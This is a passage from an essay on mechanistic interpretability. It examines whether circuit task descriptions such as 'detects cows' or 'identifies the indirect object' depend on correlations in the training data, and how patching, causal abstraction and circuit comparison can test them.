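Tests in A have the same limitation. If the cow network gets 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures right, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 pictures, it would be about 0.14. But both margins apply only to pictures from A. In another environment, this network's accuracy is the share of pictures in which cows and grass are both present or both absent, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

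Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, discuss how to test whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If we test him only on Yuan vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. They add that a good test resembles the conditions in which people will use a model. If a classifier will mostly receive reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain plenty of those. By this standard, A is a good test for a network that will only receive pictures like A's.

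Evidence about a mechanism can support claims about more cases than a score can. Wu describes a program that stores a map of six places and finds routes by breadth-first search, checking every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. Because it reaches nearer places first, the first route it finds to any place is a shortest one. This argument applies even to routes nobody has requested, as long as the map is accurate and the program runs properly. It doesn't apply to journeys whose length depends on the time of day. For neural networks that follow a procedure only approximately, Wu thinks an explanation may support a fallible prediction over a stated range of inputs, and recommends reporting which kind of support a claim has.

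The evidence about Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, extends beyond its training data. Researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board and found that its predicted moves changed accordingly, even for positions that can't arise in ordinary play. Wu concludes that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. The experiments don't show whether the network could work out the rules of a different game from examples.

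If we know that the cow circuit responds to grass, we can predict its response to any picture, tested or not. A prediction about cows also requires the assumption that cows and grass appear together in the new pictures, and nothing in the circuit supports that. The claim "This circuit detects cows" therefore went further than evidence from A could support, whether or not it was true.

### Four verdicts on the cow circuit

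It is harder to settle whether the task description was true. At least four verdicts are defensible for a circuit that gave mostly right answers in environment A and mostly wrong ones in environment C, where the pairing of cows and grass is reversed.

| Verdict | Was "detects cows" true in A? | What changed in C? |
|---|---|---|
| It never did the task | No | Its failure became obvious |
| It did the task in A | Yes | It stopped doing the task |
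| The description was a useful gloss | It was useful, but it didn't describe the mechanism | It stopped being useful |
| Detecting cows is its function | Yes, in the sense that it had this function and mostly performed it | It still has the function but performs it badly |

The main argument that the circuit never did the task is that the circuit itself didn't change. Even in A, it would have output "cow" for any empty field. Lecture notes from the University of Houston give the same argument against the idea that a learning period can fix what a mental state means. Suppose an animal learns to enter some state when it sees a mouse, and later a shrew triggers the state too. If a shrew would also have triggered it during learning, the state seems to have meant "mouse or shrew" from the start, even if no shrew appeared then.

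Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability seems to support this verdict. They propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when "trying" to do it. The word "would" covers cases that haven't occurred, so a network that would miss most cows on beaches can't detect cows in general. But their definition also allows for narrower abilities, such as detecting cows in pictures like A's.

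Geiger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a child who succeeds at their task of judging whether two pairs both match or both differ. If the child then fails when the pictures show arrows instead of faces, they would conclude that the original test missed the ability it was meant to measure, and that the child's internal state represents sameness only within some limited domain, if at all.

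Richmond's Narrow Externalism holds that only the current environment counts. Applied to task descriptions, it implies that the circuit did the task in A, which has the advantage of treating the 950 right answers as more than luck. But "in A" can mean two things. It may mean that the circuit detected cows while it was receiving pictures from A and stopped when the pictures changed. Or it may describe what the circuit does with A's pictures, in which case the circuit has lost nothing, since it would still get 950 of the same 1,000 pictures right after years in C.

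Egan would call the description a gloss. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) allows that in a radically different world we might not be able to say what a visual system's states represented, though we would still know which function it computed. If the description is a gloss, we should expect the cow circuit to keep responding to grass, and we can explain why calling it a cow detector was helpful in A.

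Anyone who thinks that training or the designers' purposes gave the circuit the job of finding cows can say that it still has that job in C. This view explains why the circuit's wrong answers there count as mistakes and why developers should repair it, but it doesn't predict how many mistakes there will be.

All four verdicts fit every output the circuit will ever give, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the verdicts lead people to expect different things. Someone who hears that a circuit "detects cows" will probably expect it to find a cow on a beach.

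### If any correlation will do

The claim that the circuit did the task in A may be trivial. If matching the presence of cows 95 per cent of the time is enough to count as doing the task, the circuit was doing many other tasks too. Its answers match the presence of grass perfectly, and they may also match whether the picture shows farmland or was taken in summer.

We can even invent tasks to fit the circuit. If we list the 500 pictures in A to which the network answers "cow" and call them "targets", the circuit detects targets without error. The list doesn't cover new pictures, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to decide which of ten new pictures are targets. The circuit's perfect record therefore fits 1,024 tasks, each with different correct answers for the new pictures.

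In C, when the circuit answers "cow", the picture usually contains no cow. If a strong correlation is enough to determine the task, the circuit now detects pictures without cows, with 95 per cent accuracy, and "cow" is a misleading name for its output. The circuit has then switched tasks without becoming less successful, which is strange because the verdict was supposed to describe how it lost its task.

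The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports a related objection that Jerry Fodor raised in 1984. Some theories hold that a brain state means "dog" because dogs cause it in normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor asked why the state should still mean "dog" in bad light, when foxes cause it too. If its meaning changed with the light, someone who took a fox for a dog in bad light would not be making a mistake.

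Causal experiments on a circuit don't remove the problem by themselves. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's so that interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. They discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that allows any mapping, however complicated. It shows that a network implements every algorithm for a task if it gives the right answers, is large enough, and has layers that lose almost no information.

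Such mappings are hard to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with multi-layered neural networks. Geiger and colleagues accept that these mappings count as implementations but deny that they always explain much. They think a good explanation should also help us predict what a system will do with new inputs. They warn that researchers who search for a variable inside a network may find one that works only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search.

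Egan has another way to rule out unwanted descriptions. Our visual system wouldn't be a market monitor even if its states happened to match movements of the stock market, because we started by asking how people see, and the visual system has no causal connection to share prices. The invented "targets" fail for a similar reason, because nobody wanted to find them until we had seen the circuit's outputs.

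A requirement of causal connection is harder for the cow circuit to meet. The edge of an object causes a change in brightness, which affects the visual system. Pneumonia causes the shadow a doctor looks for on an X-ray. But a cow doesn't cause the grass it is standing on. If someone edited the cow out of a picture and filled the gap with grass, the circuit would still answer "cow". Cows and grass go together in A because of where farmers keep cows and how people chose the pictures.

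So if a circuit can detect only what causes its output, this one never detected cows, even in A. If cows and the output need only share a cause, "detects cows" is acceptable in A, but "detects farmland" may be just as acceptable. We would then be choosing cows because we were interested in them, which makes the description a gloss in Egan's sense. The claim that the circuit did the task in A is hard to defend as a separate verdict, unless it means only that the answers there were mostly right.

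### What a heart needs

Adding "in A" may also seem uninformative, because every function depends on background conditions. A heart can't pump without blood, but we don't add "in an environment with blood" when we say that it pumps. So it isn't obvious why the cow circuit's need for cows on grass should count against it.

A mechanism needs some conditions in its surroundings to run, and it needs certain correlations to hold there for its output to match a task. A heart, for example, has nothing to pump without blood. In carbon monoxide poisoning, it can keep pumping, but the blood carries less oxygen, so "pumps blood" is still true while "keeps the body supplied with oxygen" may be false.

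Tree rings, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make the difference clearer. Twelve rings normally mean that a tree has lived for twelve years. In a very bad year, the weather may interfere with growth so much that a tree adds no ring. If the same kind of tree is planted where there are two growing seasons a year and adds a ring in each, twelve rings mean six years, even though nothing has interfered with its growth. The tree still adds one ring per growing season, and only the number of growing seasons in a year has changed.

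For a network, the earlier formula for accuracy, Σ p(x) r(x), shows the difference. Here p(x) is how often input x occurs, and r(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a faulty program swaps the red and green values in every picture before the network receives it. The same photograph may now get a different answer, so the fault can change r(x). Moving from A to C changes only p(x), because each photograph gets the same answer as before. We can distinguish the two kinds of dependence by giving the system the same input before and after the change and comparing its answers.

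Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction when they treat a language model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, as a background condition instead of part of the model. A model with the wrong tokenizer would fail to translate French because it was receiving the wrong numbers, and that failure would be a poor reason to deny that it can translate French.

The distinction depends on what we count as the input. Egan discusses a world in which light travels along bent paths. The part of the visual system that works out depth would compute the same mathematical output there, but the output would no longer correspond to depth. If the input is the pair of images in the eyes, the mechanism works as before and the correlation between its output and depth has failed. If the input is the scene in front of the eyes, the same scene now produces a different answer, so the mechanism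 needs light to travel in straight lines, among other conditions, to work. The input to a network that sorts photographs is clearly the photograph, but for a camera system on a farm, we would have to decide whether fog changes the input or interferes with the system.

Failure under some background conditions is not enough to support the "never did it" verdict. If doing a task meant succeeding in all conditions, no calculator would add, because batteries run down. It is more reasonable to require that r(x) be 1 for nearly all the inputs the description covers, as long as the mechanism is running properly. The network that adds modulo 113 meets this requirement, and Llama3-8B comes close for sums of numbers up to 300. The cow circuit is right about only two of the four kinds of picture. An unqualified "detects cows" covers all four, so by this requirement the description was false even in A.

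### Reading a model's beliefs from its internals

The same problem affects attempts to read a model's beliefs and goals from its activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes thought logging, a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and considers likely. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

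Externalism about content makes such a log harder to write. In Hilary Putnam's version of Twin Earth, that planet's oceans contain a liquid that seems just like water but isn't H₂O, so identical people on Earth and Twin Earth have beliefs about different liquids. If the same holds for AI, even a perfect record of a model's activations won't fully determine what it believes.

Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this. We could include facts about the environment when we interpret the system, but it isn't obvious how to specify those facts, and we may not know them all. We could limit the log to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or we could use facts about the environment where we have them and more cautious descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

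If we include the environment in the cow network's log, we have to decide which environment matters. Williams and colleagues list a model's inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations as things that might determine what a state represents. According to Chalmers, some theories rely on correlations from evolution or learning, and others on correlations in the current environment. If the network learned in A and now works in C, a theory of the first kind might allow the entry "there is a cow", but one of the second kind would not. With narrow content, the entry might be "there is a pattern like grass in this picture", which would be the same in both environments.

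Chalmers thinks that all mental states have narrow content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. Egan, who saw no need for narrow content in Marr's theory, says a useful notion of it has been "notoriously hard to specify". She relies on the mathematical function for prediction instead.

The probes researchers use to fill in a log can introduce the same error. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something from a network's activations. A probe for cows trained on pictures from A could score 95 per cent by detecting the network's response to grass. Chalmers notes that researchers often check a probe by changing the activations and observing what the network does. For the cow network, that check would show only that the activations affect the answer, not whether they stand for cows or for grass.

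The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that externalist theories, on which meaning depends on history and surroundings, can apply to AI systems once we remove the parts that fit only human beings. On a view like theirs, the network's output could mean "cow" in all three environments because the network got its labels from people who used the word that way. The output for an empty field would then be meaningful but false. But this doesn't make the network good at detecting cows or show what any circuit inside it represents.

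*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a 2025 manuscript in which Cappelen and Dever take their view further, defending a "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, with its own beliefs and desires. They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them together. Even if they are right about ChatGPT, this method applies to the system as a whole, so we can't use it to decide which task to attribute to one circuit.

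### Explaining old answers and predicting new ones

The verdicts are useful for different purposes. To explain why the cow network got 950 pictures right in A, we have to say both that its circuit responds to grass and that cows and grass usually appeared together there. The gloss "cow" connects these facts to the question people wanted the network to answer. So the best verdict for explaining past success is that the description was a useful gloss, and we should also state the regularity that made it useful.

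Suppose someone wants to use the network on a new collection. Out of every 100 pictures, 30 show a cow on grass, 20 show a cow elsewhere, 10 show grass without a cow, and 40 show neither. Someone who knows that the circuit responds to grass will expect 30 errors, because it will miss the 20 cows that aren't on grass and give false alarms on the 10 pictures of grass without a cow. If they thought instead that the circuit detected cows with 95 per cent accuracy, they would expect about 5 errors and wouldn't know which pictures would cause them.

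For prediction, it is better to say that the circuit never detected cows, provided we also say what it does respond to. Saying only that it doesn't detect cows is a useful warning but doesn't predict any particular answer. Egan argues that classifications that leave out the surroundings support more general predictions, because they cover the same mechanism wherever it is. The claim that the circuit's function is to find cows is useful for a different purpose, because developers can use it to identify the 30 wrong answers as faults to correct.

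Researchers usually don't know a real circuit's whole function, so they may have to rely on its past performance. If the circuit did the task in A, that can still support a prediction about more pictures from A. It gives little support for predictions about other pictures unless there is reason to think the same regularity holds there.

Researchers seldom want only to explain a fixed set of past answers. Geiger and colleagues point out that we see only a small sample of what a system does, that we may want to know how it will respond to further training, and that a task usually extends well beyond the examples anyone has listed. Readers will therefore tend to take the claim that a circuit does a task as a prediction, so the evidence has to be good enough to support one.

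By this standard, "identifies the indirect object" was never warranted as an unqualified description of the circuit in GPT-2 small, because the circuit could succeed on the templates either by finding the receiver or by finding the name that occurs once. The evidence warranted only a claim about sentences built from those templates, even if the circuit had turned out to handle every English sentence correctly. "Recognises professions" would have had the same weakness as a description of the biography classifier, because gender and profession always matched in its training data. "Adds whole numbers up to 300, with about 97 per cent accuracy" is better supported, because it states the range the researchers tested and how often the model was right within it.

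## How can one test whether a task description depends on the training data?

To test a task description, researchers need inputs for which it and competing descriptions imply different answers, and the indirect-object templates contain no such inputs. The network's answers on these inputs can reveal that it relies on a proxy for the task, but only experiments on the network's internal components can show whether the same components still produce the answers after the data change.

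### Inputs that separate the proxy from the task

Researchers can test the invented cow network on images of cows without grass and grass without cows. If a dataset contains no such images, they have to make some.

Editing a picture gives more control than finding a new one, because the rest of the picture stays the same. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes programs that look for the smallest meaningful edit that changes a classifier's answer. In its example, the classifier's task is to recognise smiling. If the program changes the mouth, the classifier probably uses the right feature. If it leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more visible, the classifier may be relying on the watermark. Nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand. But very small changes that look like random noise can also change the answer,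 without revealing any feature a person could name.

Another option is to change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave the small language model phi-1.5 logical expressions containing only "True", "False" and "not". Adding parentheses, which can't change the value of such an expression, lowered the model's accuracy by 40 per cent.

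Rai and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on a variant in which the name that occurs once is not the receiver. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", the right continuation is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver. They count this as indirect object identification, although a model that always named the receiver would get it wrong. GPT-2 small got 94.8 per cent of these sentences right. That fits the rule of choosing the name that occurs once well, but the accuracy is for the whole model, which might also have used the grammar, so it doesn't show what the 26 heads contributed.

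### Patching between inputs that differ in one respect

Researchers can test what a circuit responds to by patching, or copying its activations from one run into another, between inputs that differ only in the proxy or only in the task relation. When two pictures had the same background and only one contained a cow, patching the cow circuit never changed the answer. But copying its activations from a picture of a cow on grass into a run on a picture of a cow on a beach changed the answer from "no cow" to "cow" every time.

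*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the partner for each input in advance, because the choice of partner largely defines the task. The usual partner for an indirect-object sentence replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name. This removes the repetition, but it also changes who gives the drink. Adding "Mary was talking on the phone" before John gives the drink would be better for this test, because it changes which names repeat without changing the giver or receiver.

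*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a successful patch doesn't prove a component is the only cause of a behaviour, and a failed one doesn't prove the component is irrelevant. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new kinds of prompt, and control patches of unrelated states.

Patching one component at a time also misses some interactions. Suppose component A normally has the value 1 and component B always computes 2A, so B is normally 2. Compare two possible rules for the output:

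output = B

output = B + (A − 1)(B − 2A)

If we set A to 3 and let B respond, B becomes 6 and both rules give 6. If we leave A at 1 and set B to 5, both rules give 5. The rules disagree only if we change both components. With A = 3 and B = 5, for instance, the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 3.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much patching one component at a time can miss when the connections are linear, as they are here. For a cubic formula in two variables, the method leaves three combinations of the ten coefficients undetermined. With five variables, it leaves 40 combinations of the 56 coefficients undetermined. This matters for new data because a shift in the data can change many components at once.

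Kadu and colleagues also tested whether the problem affects the indirect-object circuit. They changed an S-Inhibition Head, then directly controlled a Name Mover Head's output and measured its effect. The effect changed by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size, and a repeat with 24 new prompts met the limits they had set in advance. The earlier measurements therefore seem to still apply for this pair of heads. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

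### Running the old circuit on new data

Once researchers know what a circuit responds to, they can test whether it still produces the network's answers after the data shifts. To do this, they isolate the circuit found on the old data, run it on the new data, and compare its answers with the whole network's, input by input. Comparing the circuit's answers with the correct labels is a separate test.

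Average scores can hide large mismatches. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched the original indirect-object task for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differed most. They differed far more on these inputs than on average, and some of the inputs involved romantic settings. A score well above 1 is also a mismatch. Nainani and colleagues found such a score when the receiver's name was repeated.

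The way researchers isolate a circuit can also affect its score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a circuit may score well because it fits the replacement activations around it. It can then get a higher faithfulness score than another circuit of the same size, yet reproduce the model's behaviour less well on unseen prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only a circuit's own connections with keeping every outgoing connection of the components they start from. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

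*Certified Circuits* tested circuits found using the ImageNet image collection on four other collections. To find a circuit for a class such as African crocodiles, the method deletes each example image with a probability of 0.6, searches for a circuit using the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that appear in more than 95 per cent of the circuits found. On ImageNet, these certified circuits recognised their classes with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits. On ImageNet-A, which is much harder, the figures were 94 and 60 per cent. In language tasks, certified circuits used up to 80 per cent fewer connections with no loss of accuracy.

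These scores measure how often the circuits gave the correct label. The whole network got only 7 per cent of the ImageNet-A images right, so a circuit that gets 94 per cent right isn't reproducing the network's behaviour. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent on the crocodile images, so the test doesn't show whether the crocodile circuit can tell a crocodile from an empty river bank.

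The certificate covers small changes to the example images. With the default settings for vision, it guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that the selected components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced one image. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes. This helps to remove components that were included because of a few odd images, but not components that respond to a reliable proxy. If 95 per cent of the cow pictures show grass, almost every random subset of them will also mostly show grass, and the search will keep choosing the components that respond to it.

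### Finding the circuit again

If the old circuit no longer matches the network, researchers can search for a circuit on the new data and compare the two. Shared connections are a poor basis for the comparison, because a network can contain very different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits that overlapped as little as possible. They found two that were both 100 per cent accurate. Together the circuits had 2,351 distinct connections, of which they shared only 96 (4.1 per cent).

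*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that repeated searches can return different circuits even on data of the same kind. Researchers therefore need to repeat the search on the old data to see how much the circuits vary without a shift. They also need to run each circuit on both the old and new data. Together with the network's accuracy on the new data, these results can show whether the same circuit is still in use but fails, or a different circuit has taken over.

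| Does the old circuit match the network on the new data? | Does the network still do the task? | How does the new circuit compare? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Interchangeable with the old one | The circuit is the same, but its task description has become false |
| No | Yes | Matches the network where the old one doesn't | A different circuit has taken over and does the task |
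| No | No | Matches the network where the old one doesn't | A different circuit has taken over and fails at the task |
| Yes | Yes | Interchangeable with the old one | The task description has survived this shift |

Before concluding that a task description has become false, researchers should check whether the stated function still predicts the circuit's outputs. If it doesn't, the circuit may be malfunctioning. If no small circuit matches the network on the new data, the computation may have spread across many components, or the search may have failed to find the right circuit.

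### Several circuits for one task

Rai and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 136 pairs of task variants. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the other variant. To allow for chance, they estimated how much each score varied when they resampled the 200 test prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer only if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than this variation, which was typically 5.6 points on a scale where 100 means a perfect match.

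In most pairs, only one circuit transferred, which may mean that one mechanism includes the other. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers didn't handle sums of three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. All seven came from indirect-object sentences or from questions about which object is in which box.

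The steepest drop described was in the box task, where a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object no longer matched the whole model on questions about the eighth. The whole model answered 96 per cent of questions about the first object correctly, 98 per cent about the fourth and 99 per cent about the seventh. The paper doesn't list the model's accuracy for the eighth, but these scores suggest that the model could still do the task and used other components for later positions.

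This is not yet evidence of a fixed mechanism losing its task, because the researchers designed the variants to preserve the relation between input and correct answer rather than to break a proxy's link to it. In the box task, the old circuit stops matching the network, although the network is probably still right. The cow circuit still matches its network when that network is wrong.

Some of the failures may also have occurred because the circuits contained only 5 per cent of each model's connections. A search on one variant could leave out a connection that the same mechanism needs for another. The overlap between circuits doesn't show whether this happened, since the median was 45 per cent for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 54 per cent for pairs in which both did.

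Sun compared circuits for 64 kinds of addition in Gemma-2-2b, defined by the number of digits in each number. For each kind, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by how much removing them affected the answer, without choosing which ones to keep. Linking kinds whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were mostly in different groups from those with the longer number second. The order also affected accuracy, which was 70 per cent for a six-digit number plus a two-digit number but 47 per cent the other way round.

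These results support Sun's suggestion that unstable circuits can be a warning sign of uneven performance. They don't show that the model has five ways of adding, because the number of groups depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 gives only one group, and as the cut-off approaches 1, nearly every kind of sum forms its own group. Sun also acknowledges that circuits with different rankings can carry out the same procedure.

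### Implementing an algorithm on some inputs

The condition that Geiger and colleagues set for implementing an algorithm, that matching interventions have matching effects, comes from a formal theory called causal abstraction. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and another, ω, translates the interventions. The condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

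for every intervention i in a stated set, where Run gives the states that result from running the network or the algorithm.

Suppose we think the cow network implements the algorithm "check for a cow, then answer". To test this, we copy the circuit's activations from one picture into a run on another. The algorithm predicts that the answer will now depend on whether the first picture contains a cow, but it actually depends on whether that picture shows grass. For pictures drawn at random from A, the prediction is right 95 per cent of the time. It is right 50 per cent of the time in B and only 5 per cent in C, which reverses A's correlation. The algorithm "check for grass, then answer" predicts correctly every time in all three.

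The choice of inputs can give the wrong algorithm a perfect score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyses only inputs that a network gets right, so that the network's mistakes don't count against an otherwise good interpretation. For the cow network, this would leave only cows on grass and pictures with neither. On those pictures, "check for a cow" predicts the result of every patch correctly, even in C, so researchers looking for a shortcut need to keep the inputs that the network gets wrong.

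Li and colleagues also show how to find the inputs on which an interpretation works. They trained a model to judge whether "(P and Q) or R" is true, where P, Q and R are simple comparisons between tokens. One internal feature behaved like the final answer in about 78 per cent of patching tests. They grouped inputs by whether patches between them worked and found a large group in which P and Q were almost never both true. For those inputs, the answer almost always matches R, so a feature that tracks only R looks as if it tracks the final answer. If the original dataset had contained only such inputs, the feature would have passed nearly every test. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) similarly divides the input space and assigns a different algorithm to each part.

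Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which interventions we allow. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires the two to agree for every input and every intervention. It describes a network that answers every input correctly but fails when researchers patch its internal states. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives two causal models that fail a strict test of abstraction but pass a weaker one that excludes one kind of intervention. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it states which inputs and interventions it covers.

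An algorithm that describes a network on only some inputs can still help predict its behavior, because researchers can check whether the network is following the algorithm on a new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) checks this by testing whether the algorithm's key variables are present in a model's activations. On unfamiliar inputs, this test predicted the correctness of the model's answers better than methods that used features without a known causal role.

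### A three-part description

A task description should state the function the circuit computes, the regularity that makes this function useful for the task, and the environments in which researchers have tested the description. For the cow circuit, we could say: "This circuit outputs 'cow' when a picture shows grass. It detects cows only where cows and grass appear together. In A, it is right 95 per cent of the time."

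The indirect-object claim needs more rewriting. Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode*, a guide to the evidence for claims about circuits, gives two versions of it. In one, the model works out which named person is the indirect object. The other lists the steps the heads carry out. According to the guide, patching supports only the step-by-step version, and high faithfulness on one set of prompts doesn't establish a claim about the whole task. The distinction is useful, but even the step-by-step version takes the labels "subject" and "indirect object" from English grammar.

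A three-part version would be: "These 26 heads in GPT-2 small raise the score of a name that occurs once above that of a name that occurs twice. The higher-scoring name is the indirect object when the giver's name occurs twice and the receiver's occurs once. Wang and colleagues tested the isolated circuit on sentences from 15 templates, and it kept 87 per cent of the model's average score gap between the two names." A reader would then know not to rely on the circuit for a sentence in which Mary's name occurs twice and she receives the drink.

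Some task descriptions depend on almost no regularities in the training data. "Adds modulo 113" requires only that the tokens stand for the usual numbers, and researchers have checked every pair of inputs. Other descriptions that look mathematical depend on more. Mechanistic Validity regards a GPT-2 circuit that completes ranges of years as a well-supported case, because researchers tested it with 11 sentence frames and with years from 1000 to 2000. The circuit favours a larger number for the second year. This gives a sensible range because writers usually put the earlier year first and later years usually have larger numbers. In "from 300 to 250 BC", the later year has the smaller number, so a three-part description should mention that the circuit's task depends on later years having larger numbers.

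### Regularities that nobody has noticed

Nobody can list every regularity in a training set. If we describe pictures by 30 features, each present or absent, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations. Any feature or combination of features might correlate with cows in a particular collection. Researchers can make inputs that break the regularities they suspect, but they can't do this for every regularity. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers often have only a vague definition of the task itself.

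Stating which environments were tested helps, because any property that all the tested inputs share could be part of an unnoticed regularity. For example, the indirect-object sentences all used common English first names. Rai and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Person X", one of the changes for which neither circuit transferred to the other variant.

Automatic methods can find some divisions that researchers haven't thought of. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered for each one, without telling the method which variant a prompt came from. For all seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, the method put most of the prompts from the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, its groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones. Such methods can only sort the inputs they receive. If every cow in a collection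 stands on grass, grouping the pictures won't show what the network does with a cow on a beach.
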